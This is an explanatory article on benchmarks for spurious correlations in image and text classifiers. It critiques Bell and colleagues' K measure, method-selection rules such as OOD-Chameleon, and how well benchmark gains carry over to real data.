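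The likely cause is DFR's group balancing. Some groups in NICO++ seem to have at most one validation image, and cutting every group to that size could leave about six images per class for refitting the last layer. Balancing only the classes would leave far more. DFR's low score is therefore a reason to be cautious about balancing hundreds of tiny groups, but it is weak evidence about how well DFR handles one strong spurious correlation.

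Small test groups probably explain much of the remaining NICO++ ranking. CRT had the highest worst-group accuracy, 43.3 ± 2.7%, and its reweighted version had the lowest, 23.3 ± 1.4%, although their average accuracies were nearly equal (85.2% and 85.0%). Three runs at 40%, 40% and 50% would give exactly the first result, and three at 25%, 25% and 20% would give the second. If the worst groups had four or five images, the best and worst methods differed by about one image per run. Yang and colleagues also selected these models by their test scores, which favors lucky results.

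Bell and colleagues later ran the methods themselves and selected models on validation data. LISA did best on Waterbirds, with 87.0%, and DFR did best on CelebA.

### What should a valid benchmark do?

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

- **ERM must fail on some group.** They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
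- **Methods must get different scores.** The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Similar benchmarks must rank methods similarly.** This is convergent validity, an idea from the theory of measurement: two tests of the same thing should give similar results.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that the correlation between class and attribute is not enough, because it ignores how easily a network can learn each of them. If every Waterbirds background were pure noise, the labels would be as strongly correlated as before, but no network could use the correlation. They therefore compare two trained networks, one using ERM and one giving each group equal total weight:

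$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{ERM network})}.$$

The published values are small enough that they must be averages per example. If the ERM network typically assigns a probability of 0.20 to the correct label of a waterbird on land, and the reweighted network assigns 0.75, then $K = \ln(0.75/0.20) = 1.32$, the value for Waterbirds. CelebA's 2.39 corresponds to a probability ratio of about 11. A negative $K$ means that reweighting made the worst group's correct labels less probable.

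| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Requirements met |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 points | all |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | all |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | all |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | all |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | all |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | all |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | first two |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | all |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | none |
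| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | first two |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | all |

Bell and colleagues built two of these datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it has the same $K$. The task in the other is to tell whether a photograph shows an animal or a plant, with the continent as the attribute. A network can hardly detect the continent, and $K$ is low. On altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose with the strength of the spurious correlation and with noise on the bird, and fell with noise on the background. The $K$ values were almost the same with group DRO as with reweighting, with a correlation of 0.97.

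### Does K measure spurious correlation?

$K$ measures how much equal group weights help the worst group, whatever the reason, so datasets with different problems can have similar values. CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with very few healthy patients, has a slightly higher $K$ than Waterbirds, yet its attribute and class are almost unrelated, with a Cramér's V of 0.03. The gain on CheXpert comes mainly from class balance, which equal group weights also provide.

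Another reason to doubt the value for NICO++ is that $K$ uses only the worst test group, which in that dataset may contain a handful of photographs.

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$. The score is how fast the correlation falls as that difference grows. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest score, 0.41, but the comparison includes a near-copy of each with an identical $K$, which probably raises their scores. MetaShift scores 0.15, and the three benchmarks that fail score between −0.04 and 0.03.

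The case against MultiNLI is weak. Bell and colleagues note that values of $K$ from an image network and a language model are not comparable, and they leave CivilComments out of a later test for that reason, but nearly all the benchmarks MultiNLI is compared with consist of images. Group DRO also gains a lot on MultiNLI when it has group labels, which shows that the dataset can be used to find useful differences between methods.

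The conclusion about ImageNet-9 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on $K$. ERM's group accuracies are nearly equal, so a remedy has little to correct. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a similar criticism of many popular tests of distribution shift. On those tests, ERM often does best, and models that are more accurate on familiar data are generally more accurate on the new data too. The paper argues that this happens because the datasets contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation.

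Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models or methods are ranked. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which tests the convergent validity of 56 general AI benchmarks, therefore repeats its analysis separately for 27 older and 26 newer models. For subpopulation-shift benchmarks, a similar safeguard would be to recompute the correlations leaving out one method at a time.

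### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ for the new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using the method that did best on it. They compared this with two simpler rules. One uses the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The other uses the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was sampling equally from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy when each dataset in turn is treated as the new one.

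| New dataset | Group DRO | Equal draws | Winner on the closest benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Coloured digits | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |
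| **Average** | 71.50% | 72.33% | 71.85% |

The closest-benchmark rule beat both alternatives on four of the eight datasets. Bell and colleagues count five, but they include NICO++, where the rule selected equal draws and so tied with that alternative. Always using equal draws was half a point better than the rule on average across all eight datasets, because the rule did badly on MetaShift.

Most of the wins are tiny. On CelebA, a win of 0.19 points amounts to a third of one image in a group of 180. The largest win, 1.11 points on Waterbirds, amounts to about seven of 642 images and is smaller than the standard error of a single score.

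Dollar Street, the most realistic test, is a set of household photographs from around the world. Bell and colleagues turned it into a task with 42 object classes and geographic regions as groups. Earlier work had found that image models do much worse outside Western countries. The rule raised accuracy in the worst region by 0.60 percentage points over group DRO. Even if the two models disagreed on only 10% of the images, that region would need about 11,000 test photographs for this gain to equal two standard errors.

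The choice of method behind that gain was also close to random. Focal loss did best on NICO++, the closest benchmark, with 37.78% against 33.33% for group DRO. Runs at 40%, 40% and 33.3% would average to the first figure, and three runs at 33.3% to the second. The recommendation for Dollar Street may therefore have depended on a few photographs. Dollar Street's low $K$ also suggests that spurious correlation is not its main difficulty, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge.

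Even if the rule works, computing $K$ requires group labels and two trained networks. Someone who has those labels can instead train several other candidates and compare their worst-group accuracy directly on the new data. The rule saves computing time, which matters if there are 20 methods to tune, but it doesn't save any labelling.

In the same experiments, group DRO, reweighting, equal draws and CRT had high median scores and varied relatively little between benchmarks, so any of them is a reasonable starting point when group labels are available.

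### Learning which method to use

Eleven benchmarks are very few examples from which to learn what works where. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, made hundreds by resampling existing datasets:

1. **Create the tasks.** They drew 720 small datasets from CelebA, varying the size, the class and attribute, the balance of each, and how often the two agreed.
2. **Try the methods.** On each task they trained ERM, group DRO, subsampling, oversampling and logit adjustment, which demands a larger margin for rare groups.
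3. **Train a selector.** A small network learned to predict which methods would come within five points of the best, using only a description of the training set.

The description includes the dataset's size, the degree of each imbalance, and how tightly images cluster by attribute compared with class in a pretrained network's features. The selector therefore needs no training runs on the new task. The table gives average worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-18 on tasks not used to train the selector.

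| Choice of method | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always ERM | 42.2% | 52.9% |
| Always group DRO | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Always subsampling | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Learned selector | 52.3% | 61.0% |
| Best method for each task, known afterwards | 55.1% | 63.6% |

The selector, trained only on CelebA, beat the best fixed choice by 2.1 points on CelebA and 1.1 on MetaShift. With CLIP features, the gains were 2.3 and 0.8 points. A version that looked up the most similar earlier tasks, much as Bell and colleagues do, reached only 50.7% on CelebA, half a point above always subsampling. Similarity alone therefore helped little in choosing a method, even with hundreds of examples.

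A decision tree did almost as well as the network, and its rules are readable. They favour subsampling when the shift is severe and the dataset is not too small, logit adjustment when the shift is large but examples are scarce, and ERM or oversampling when the shift is mild.

These rules partly reflect how Jiang and Teney trained the models. They mostly fitted a last layer to fixed features, used the same hyperparameters throughout, and trained to convergence. Long training weakens group DRO and oversampling much more than subsampling, so early stopping could change the rules. The selector covers only tasks with two classes and one two-valued attribute, and Jiang and Teney leave real-world tests such as WILDS to future work.

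### Do benchmark winners help on real data?

Gains may be smaller outside the benchmarks. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods that use groups suit Waterbirds and CelebA because the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly between groups. These methods may not work for subtler shifts that involve many features at once.

How much a remedy helps also depends on the amount of training data. In that paper's experiment with coloured digits, ERM reached 69.0% on shifted data after training on 500 examples, and the best remedy reached 74.5%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0% and 91.5%. A remedy that looks valuable on a small benchmark may therefore add little on a larger dataset with the same kind of correlation.

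*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS as evidence that large gaps persist under natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. It also cites DomainBed, an earlier comparison that traced many reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

*SpurCon* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. It reports that its new method had the best worst-group accuracy on three very different datasets: Waterbirds, skin lesions from ISIC 2020, and CheXpert. But the method's inventors ran the comparison, and all three are established research datasets.

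None of these studies tests a classifier after deployment, for instance by running a benchmark's winner on patients whom a hospital admits later. A small local test could still detect large differences. With 100 labelled images from the group of concern, a gap between 60% and 80% accuracy is about three standard errors, even if each model is tested on its own sample. Detecting a two-point gap near 80% would take about 3,200 images per model.
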